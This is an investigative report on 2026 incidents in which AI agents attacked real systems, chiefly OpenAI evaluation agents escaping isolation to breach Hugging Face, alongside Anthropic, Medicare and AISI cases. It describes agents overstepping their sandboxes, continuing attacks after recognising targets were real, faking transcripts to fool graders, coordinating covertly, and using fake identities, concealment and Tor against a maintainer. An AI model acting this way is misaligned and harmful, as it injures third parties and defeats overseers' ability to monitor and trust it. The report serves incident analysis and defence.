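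Dragos's findings partly support Mittelsteadt and colleagues' forecast about fresh code, because Claude rewrote its tools quickly. Claude took two days to turn a basic program for controlling compromised machines into one of professional quality, work that Dragos estimates would normally take days or weeks. However, the techniques behind the new code were already public, so detection rules for familiar actions could still have matched them.

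The Monterrey case is therefore limited evidence of dangerous autonomy. Dragos says it has not seen AI autonomously disrupt industrial infrastructure in any real attack. It thinks AI mainly helps intruders notice industrial systems they would not otherwise have recognised. Claude identified the server's importance within hours of the break-in, and such speed leaves defenders less time to find an intruder in the office network before the industrial systems come under attack.

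### Three governments in autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, the European Commission, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the Canadian government detected attacks that officials later linked to AI. Unlike Anthropic and Dragos, these officials represented the victims. They gave some detection dates but very little detail about what the AI had done.

The Commission detected the attack on its systems on 22 October and confirmed it on 26 October after an initial investigation. It took several applications offline and had restored most of them by 19 November, when Politico reported the attack and the Commission publicly acknowledged it. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called it "an AI generated cyber campaign", according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He said the attackers had misused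 a publicly available AI tool, but he did not name it.

"AI generated" could mean that an agent ran the attack, but Regnier did not say so. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* also quotes him on the misuse of AI tools to find vulnerabilities, which would be a narrower role for AI. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the team that handles cyber security for EU institutions, had detected that the attackers were using ARTEX, a free program that uses language models to run much of a security test on its own. CERT-EU had publicly warned about ARTEX on 5 November, after seeing similar activity against other EU bodies.

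The attacker may have done harm in the four days between detection and confirmation. In a notice about ARTEX on 13 November, the FBI reported that some attackers using the program had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in less than three hours, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). An intruder that fast would have had plenty of time to act before the Commission confirmed the attack, but the Commission has not published what happened during those four days or when the attack began. Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which leaves open whether some were affected.

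The DWP, which pays British pensions and benefits, appears to have responded much faster. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that the department first detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that services started going offline that evening. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, later said that officials had followed a well-rehearsed plan, whereas the federal agency in the GeoServer case had never tested its plan.

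Stopping an attack in this way is disruptive. The DWP's online services were still unavailable on Monday, and the department brought in 600 extra staff to answer telephones, though it continued to pay pensions and benefits. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption might have considered this a success. The DWP found no evidence that customers' data had been lost, although some of the affected systems held personal data.

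The evidence that AI was used in the British attack is mostly an inference from how the attack looked. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated AI tools. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that later in the same answer he said the government was confirming an AI-enabled attack. His office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI. The government has not said which agency made this assessment, or whether AI helped human attackers or ran the intrusion itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly warns against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding.

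Speed is weak evidence of an AI agent, because ordinary scripts can also send many requests a second. Investigators would need to see how the attacker responded to unexpected results, or find the attacker's tools. Burnham said that later investigations supported the assessment, but he did not describe their evidence.

Canada's officials were more cautious. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) disclosed unauthorised activity in government networks over several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *Canada Detects AI-Enabled Cyber Breach on Government Digital Systems* quotes its assessment that the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools. The government then discovered on 25 November that someone had breached the foreign ministry's online system for export permits. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public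 websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that the ministry took the system offline and restored it on 28 November.

That sequence suggests that recognising one part of the activity helped officials find another. The government has not said when the intruder entered the permit system, so finding that other part may have taken several weeks. Juno News' *Canadian government besieged by a barrage of cyberattacks* reports that some departments learned of the attacks only in late November. If so, the government may have been slow to pass warnings between departments, which is a different problem from monitoring that fails to detect an AI agent.

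Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, came closer to describing autonomous activity. It said it knew of reports of suspected AI agents targeting public websites, including the government's, according to NDTV Profit's *Canada Detects AI-Assisted Cyberattack, May Shut Down Public-Facing Websites Temporarily*. But officials have not said that an agent broke into the permit system. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) notes that Canada did not link its case to the British or European ones and had not said whether the attackers took any information.

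All three governments say they detected the attacks, and none has claimed that AI defeated its monitoring. None has disclosed what raised the first alert or how long the attacker had been active by then. Canada said that many of the underlying techniques and weaknesses are well known, and that AI mainly leaves organisations less time to respond. The NCSC made a similar point about the wider rise in AI-assisted attacks. These statements support the argument about speed much more than the argument that agents behave in ways no detection rule can match.

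### How investigators can tell that an attacker used AI

Investigators in the GTG-1002 and Mexican cases had evidence from outside the victims' networks. Anthropic could inspect its customers' requests, and Gambit had the attacker's files. A victim with only its own logs may see a login, a scan and a large download without knowing whether a person, a script or an agent was responsible.

*AI Security 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, describes the same difficulty. It says that AI assistance is invisible in the data from many incidents and is therefore probably more common than any company can prove. In one unusual case, the attacker had left the development framework on a device that Sophos could examine.

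Sophos also found that an operator had used AI agents to test malware repeatedly against security products. This is evidence that the operator was trying to evade detection, but passing such tests would not show that the malware went unnoticed in a victim's network, where other tools or an analyst might also detect it.

Because AI is hard to recognise, the public record of attacks is misleading. If investigators suspect AI mainly when an attack is unusually fast, they will identify fast agents more often than slow ones. They may mistake a slow agent for a human intruder, and an agent that nobody detects will not appear in the record. Defenders or researchers discovered every known case, but that is no evidence that they discover most attacks by agents.

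The security company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running ARTEX and similar programs on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. These figures do not measure how many attacks took place, because an installation may be used against many organisations or none. The programs began as tools for legitimate security testing, so some of the installations may be harmless.

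The NCSC's guidance of 24 November advises organisations to keep comprehensive logs so that they can learn to recognise attacks by agents, and the FBI has called for preserving records of logins and changes to cloud accounts. The DWP may be able to add to the public evidence, since Burnham has asked it to arrange an expert-led review of the attack. If the reviewers publish a timeline, outsiders could see how much of the detection delay came from the software and how much from the people reading its alerts.

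## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Both companies' timelines of the attack are public. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut the agents off without knowing who was running them. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week after it ended, although its monitoring had flagged agents in the same evaluation two weeks before the attack began.

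Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the victim's first account, and the company followed it with a technical timeline on 27 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents and its own response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, examines what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two of the investigators were staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded its safeguards and its handling of the incident, and could redact non-public information. Almost everything known about OpenAI's alerts therefore comes from OpenAI.

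| Date (UTC) | Agents | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 27 June | Scan OpenAI's research network | OpenAI receives an alert but lets the evaluation continue |
| Sat 4 – Mon 6 July | Overload a shared server | OpenAI receives an alert, finds the server compromised and rebuilds it |
| Tue 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| Wed 8 July | Reach the internet again and start a new message board | |
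| Fri 10 July | Find exposed Hugging Face login tokens | |
| Sat 11 July, 04:38 | Read a file on a Hugging Face production machine | |
| Sat 11 July, 16:07 | Run their own commands there | |
| Sun 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once | |
| Mon 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action | Hugging Face cuts access that day |
| Thu 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| Fri 17 July | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
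| Sun 19 July, 12:03 | Attack OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI receives an alert |
| Sun 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |
| Mon 20 July | | The two companies connect the incidents |
| Tue 21 July | | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

### How the agents left their test environment

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI ran it with cyber safeguards off, on machines that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could still install software from an internal package server, which many of them shared. Previously unknown flaws in that server let them send requests to the internet. They could also leave messages for one another on the server.

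Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task looked for ways to cheat.

The accounts differ on why this led the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI and Fortune (2026) both say they were looking for the solutions, which Fortune reports they sought in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they mainly wanted information about the scorer. This account is more convincing because Wijk and colleagues read that reasoning. Either motive would have sent the agents to the same private datasets, so Hugging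 Face could not easily have told from its logs which one they had.

OpenAI also changed its description of the models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. The August report calls the second model an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to this prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

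### A weekend inside Hugging Face

On Friday 10 July, an agent found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Early on Saturday, an agent exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets and read a file containing the company's own credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, agents were running commands on a production machine.

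The agents then moved through the network using stolen credentials and accounts with wide permissions. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's timeline, puts the time from the first foothold to full control of machines in a production cluster at 4 hours and 53 minutes. OpenAI reports that the agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first command to administrator-level access in several clusters.

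Hugging Face says AI-assisted detection produced the first sign of the attack. A language model sorted the company's security data to separate real signals from everyday noise, and several signals together revealed the compromise. This is an example of the advantage, described earlier, of combining alerts that would mean little on their own. But the company does not say how many false alarms the system usually raises or whether ordinary rules would have caught the same activity. The security vendor Elastic claimed after the attack, when it knew the timeline, that its existing rules cover the types of behaviour involved. This suggests the behaviour was familiar, but does not show that the rules would have led anyone to the intruder.

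The disclosure gives neither the time of the first signal nor the time a person recognised the intrusion. In the other records, 57 hours and 36 minutes separate the first file read on Saturday from the last recovered action on Monday, so detection and response together took up to about 58 hours. Hugging Face puts the time inside its infrastructure at roughly two and a half days, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

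After the attack, Hugging Face improved its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". The attack began on a Saturday and ended on a Monday. The software may therefore have flagged the agents well before anyone on duty saw the warning, although Hugging Face does not say so.

Under Schwartau's condition, the response came too late to prevent the theft. By the time Hugging Face cut them off, the agents had held administrator-level access for about 33 hours. They had downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. The harm to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents accessed the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cyber evaluations.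 Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. The harm was probably small largely because the agents had a narrow goal. A criminal with the same access could have looked for other data or tried to alter what the company publishes.

### What ended the attack

Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. It also asked Modal, a cloud provider, to shut the agents out of a customer's sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that they had taken over and used as a base. These steps worked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents noted their credentials no longer functioned, and that one told the others on the message board that a token was dead.

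Because the agents cooperated, hundreds of them depended on a few stolen logins, which made cancelling credentials especially effective. Cooperation had also helped them get in. One agent found the tokens, others reproduced its first successful attack on the production machines, and another was the first to run commands there. The agents shared these discoveries within hours, whereas Lohn assumed that attackers would not share them.

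The attack had already weakened before Hugging Face ended it. Around 01:30 on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process killed them but do not know what it was, and OpenAI's report does not explain it. The number of recovered actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

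The remaining agents still did serious damage, including downloading the source code early on Monday. But if the others had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a larger attack for another day and a half before it responded. Its success in removing the last agents is therefore weak evidence of how well it would have coped with all of them.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face ran analysis agents based on a language model over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

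The size of the record makes that saving plausible. The final timeline groups about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. An analyst who spent one minute on each cluster would need about 105 hours, or thirteen working days. During an intrusion, that delay could leave stolen credentials in use because nobody had reached the log entry where they appeared.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and so has some interest in favouring them, but Wijk and colleagues also found that the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with their analysis until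 OpenAI gave them a version without filters. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders, which suggests at least a partial remedy.

Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI agents to read their material, and they report that the agents made several errors. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attacker had disguised it. The investigators caught these mistakes but expect that others remain. Hugging Face's disclosure does not describe how its staff checked their model's conclusions.

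Hugging Face recovered the logged actions largely from records that the attacking agents had left on an outside sandbox, so the count does not measure how much the company's own monitoring had recorded. The count also omits any actions that investigators could not recover, and some agents may have worked by other routes.

OpenAI and Hugging Face give different times for the early hours of the intrusion. Dubach reports that Hugging Face dates the first recovered command with full control of an outside sandbox to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table puts the agents' first command on the Modal sandbox at 08:30 and their first confirmed full control at 11:34. If both companies mean the same machine, their times for full control are about seven and a half hours apart. The order of the main events on 11–13 July is much better established, because the two companies' records broadly match.

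### Volume and failed actions

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started used the message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

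Hugging Face would not have seen most of this activity. The messages were on OpenAI's server, and 4,914 of the recovered actions (28%) date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The other 12,699 came over the next three days. On Saturday they averaged one every eleven seconds, too fast for a person to follow individually but not necessarily conspicuous on a busy public website. The agents also passed commands and results through ordinary web services, including Hugging Face's own, which may have made some of the traffic look legitimate.

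OpenAI says that some of the agents' attempts to break into systems failed, but not how many. These failures could have made the agents easier to notice, as in the Windows laboratory tests. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 12,699 later actions failed and only one failure in a thousand raised an alert. That would produce about six alerts over the weekend. They might easily go unnoticed if they were scattered, but if they involved the same machines or credentials, they would be strong evidence of an intruder.

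The estimate probably makes the defence look better than it was, because many failures may have occurred on the outside sandbox, where Hugging Face had no monitoring. OpenAI's report describes some that occurred on Hugging Face's own systems. One GPT-5.6 agent used a production machine's credentials to ask for wider access and for stored secrets, and Hugging Face's systems refused. On 10 July, Hugging Face had also rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. These automated preventive controls stopped individual actions, but unless someone investigated the refusals, the agents could keep trying other methods.

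OpenAI could see far more. The 70,000 messages and files amount to roughly one every six seconds for five days, more than any analyst could read. Detecting the problem did not require reading them all, because OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation and a single message between them was evidence that the isolation had failed. Fifty-three agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours alone, so the activity should have been easy to notice, even though its volume made the episode hard to reconstruct.

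### Alerts at OpenAI before the attack

An internal OpenAI team had already noticed such messages around 26 May, when it saw an agent using a message board on the package server during earlier training runs. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator access to the server. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

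The passive defences had all worked up to this point. OpenAI had recorded the activity, software had raised an alert, and people had read it and understood much of what it meant. They then decided not to contain the activity. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but an evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so tracing the alert to a known test may have seemed to explain it.

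The agents kept their administrator access for about nine days. Their heavy use of the server made it unavailable late on 4 July, and responders found unauthorised accounts and tools while restoring it the next day. They therefore discovered the intrusion because of an outage rather than through a rule designed to catch intruders.

This time OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and built a replacement server. But the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI let the evaluations resume on 7 July. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 that day. By 00:06, an agent had reached the internet through the new server.

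Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The events in OpenAI's report support Axios' conclusion, at least for 27 June, when staff had identified the misuse and let it continue.

### Eleven days without an alert

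OpenAI's report mentions no further alert until 19 July, although its systems were recording a great deal. The package server still held the messages when OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. OpenAI had also saved the agents' transcripts, including their often blunt written reasoning. When one agent found the message board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" Wijk and colleagues judged from a first inspection that less than 5% of the other entries in that part of the server looked like ordinary use, so legitimate activity would have done little to hide the messages.

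OpenAI lacked software that read these records while the agents were running. It already used models to monitor the reasoning of some agents, mainly those its staff used for coding, but research evaluations had little such coverage. OpenAI has since begun adding sensors to individual machines and a common minimum level of network and account monitoring, which suggests that coverage of the research systems had been uneven. Its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the report mentions no resulting alert, and the agent found another way out.

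The agents also tried to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results, where the record showed one command while the agent ran another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI and the outside investigators may define those logs differently, but the investigators say plainly that the transcripts they received contained altered results. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not human investigators. The faking therefore does not explain why OpenAI was slow to notice, but investigators should still compare an agent's transcript with records the agent cannot change.

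### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the contact under 16 July.

OpenAI's investigation began with an alert about its own network. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with the package server. Agents from a related model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left there and had used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had not recognised the earlier agents' activity, which made this easier.

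OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took full control of an underlying machine. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to disable the monitoring. An agent completed its assigned task at 17:34.

On Monday, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. OpenAI recognised only then that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

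Hugging Face's records had therefore contained a direct clue to the attacker's identity. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the address. If Hugging Face had found it by 17 July and mentioned it when OpenAI called, the companies might have connected the incidents three days earlier. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had by then reported an unknown attacker to law enforcement.

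Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, the attacker went unidentified for about a week. That is correct counting from the end of the attack. The identification came nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face and twelve days after they regained internet access.

OpenAI also needed more than a single shutdown to contain the agents. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 areas of the server used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload that used the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version running. Cancelling a password at Hugging Face could lock out hundreds of agents at once, whereas OpenAI had to find every place where it was still running the models.

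### Where the chain broke

| Episode | Record | Alert | Recognition | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | Held | Held | Responders identified the misuse | Failed: staff let the test continue |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Held | Late, after an outage | Partial: leaders missed the message board | Partial: agents escaped through a new flaw |
| OpenAI, 8–18 July | Held | None reported | Failed | Failed |
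| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Held well enough to raise alerts | Held | Held, but possibly delayed by the weekend | Worked, but after the theft |
| OpenAI, 19–20 July | Held | Held | Took a day to connect with Hugging Face | Began after five and a half hours |

Better detection software would have helped most from 8 to 18 July. OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents described their plans so openly. But OpenAI developed the expanded system after studying this attack, and the company gives no false-alarm rate. That rate matters because the people reading the alerts would soon stop trusting a monitor that also interrupted hundreds of harmless evaluations.

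Staff would also have had to respond to a page differently from how they responded on 27 June. Responders previously needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe warning is a false alarm. The June alert was not a false alarm, so this rule would have required a pause if the monitoring had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page, for example on a Saturday.

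## Intrusions by developers' and evaluators' agents that were recognised late

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself. In at least two other cases from 2026, victims learned of an intrusion only when the AI company that had run the agent told them, weeks or months later.

The table separates detection delay from disclosure delay. Detection delay here runs from the agent's first action until someone at the victim or at the organisation running the agent recognises the intrusion. Disclosure delay runs from then until the victim learns of it. Better monitoring can shorten detection delay, but disclosure delay depends on how soon people decide to pass on what they know.

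| Case | First action | Recognised | Victim told | Made public | Detection delay | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | April, day unknown | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 85–114 days | 3 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | 54 days | 29 days |
| Gemini | May, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
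| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | About 3 days | Up to 7 days |

Anthropic's row covers three intrusions, and the detection delay shown is for the earliest. In the Medicare row, 18 June is the date in the United States and 10 September is the date in Australia. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the gap as 84 days, but about 83 days passed, because the email was sent from the United States when it was still 9 September there.

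Agents using Google's Gemini models entered real systems in May, and the intrusions were confirmed in September. These dates don't show how much of the gap of about four months was detection delay, or whether any victim's monitoring raised an alert.

### Three companies that Claude entered by mistake

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real companies.

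All six were capture-the-flag exercises that used test environments from Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

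In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner for malicious packages, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

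Anthropic reached two of the three companies on 27 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic doesn't say whether the security company was one of the two. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour. This automated prevention limited the damage, but 15 systems had already run the package.

### Eighty-eight days at the Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines. The evaluation was not a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

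The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

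Services Australia went almost twelve weeks without noticing the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach without his company's email, though he could only guess.

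The agency took the portal offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September, about 88 days after the intrusion. For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out through a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* quotes the explanation that OpenAI spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform victims sooner, even with partial information.

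Services Australia took the remaining five and a half days. OpenAI had emailed an address for public reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They read the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. NIST recommends having a channel for outside reports, and this one worked, though slowly. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", which may have encouraged staff to check whether the flaw existed before treating the message as news of an intrusion.

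The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had already found that Services Australia had only partly implemented effective arrangements for investigating and responding to cyber incidents. Better arrangements might have shortened the delay by a few days in September, but avoiding the other 83 days would have required the agency to detect the intrusion itself or OpenAI to find and report it sooner.

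In November, the Australian government said it would require AI companies to report immediately when a model acts out of control, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Such a rule could have removed most of OpenAI's 29-day disclosure delay. It would not by itself have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion.

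Kwon said that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this monitoring let the company notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. Infobae does not say whether the 48 hours ran from the intrusion or from the alarm. Either way, 48 hours would be much faster than 83 days, although the victim still depended on OpenAI to tell it.

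### An alert on the fourth day at AISI

AISI's monitoring did catch its own agents while they were running. Its *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as was standard in its cyber tests. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

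Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so anyone who relied only on what remained visible on GitHub might have misread what had happened.

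The agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

In Schwartau's terms, detection took about three days and response took an hour. AISI explains that it detected the traffic afterwards through its general security monitoring, and that it had no monitoring on the evaluation itself. The alert also depended on the agent choosing to use Tor. Because AISI had permitted internet use, an agent that deceived people over an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert.

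People outside AISI stopped some of the attempted harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. But only AISI could shut the agent down. The maintainer could only reject the proposal, and the agent considered coming back under a new identity.

AISI does not mention any alert from GitHub's own monitoring. It told GitHub about the activity before publishing its report. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* dates the report to 4 August.

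### Why stored records did not stop the agents

The records were very useful once people looked at them. Anthropic identified all three of its intrusions within a day of starting its review. AISI combined automated searches of its transcripts with expert reading, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. Services Australia went through its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported.

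Searching old records on this scale is expensive. In October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. By then, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

Nobody was reading the records closely enough during the runs to stop the agents. Axelsson's arithmetic shows why live monitoring is hard. Only 6 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs contained an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. Suppose software checked every transcript, caught all six intrusions and wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand. It would flag about 147 runs, of which only 4% would be real intrusions. A team could review them afterwards in a few days, but to act on the warnings live it would have to pause about 141 harmless tests or risk ignoring a real intrusion.

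A much simpler rule would have suited Anthropic's tests, which was to flag any successful connection to a public website. The machines were supposed to be offline, so such a connection meant something had gone wrong, whatever Claude was trying to do. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines could connect. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the network before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

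AISI could not have used that rule in July, because its agents had permission to go online. It would have needed to tell an agent downloading a tool from one opening a fake account. Both might happen on the same website, so a monitor would have had to examine what the agent was doing there.

### AISI's changes to its tests

In August, AISI planned to require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and to add finer controls over where agents could connect. On 1 October, it published an update on the work that remained and its new security measures, which were stricter than the August plan. Agents under test no longer have internet access, AISI monitors each run while it is under way, and it has redesigned its evaluations.

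Taking agents offline makes monitoring easier, because an outside connection is no longer routine and can itself trigger an alert. Monitoring is still necessary in case the isolation fails, as it did at Anthropic and OpenAI.

AISI said in August that the new monitoring should be able to flag actions outside a test's scope as they happened, or block them, which would be automated prevention.

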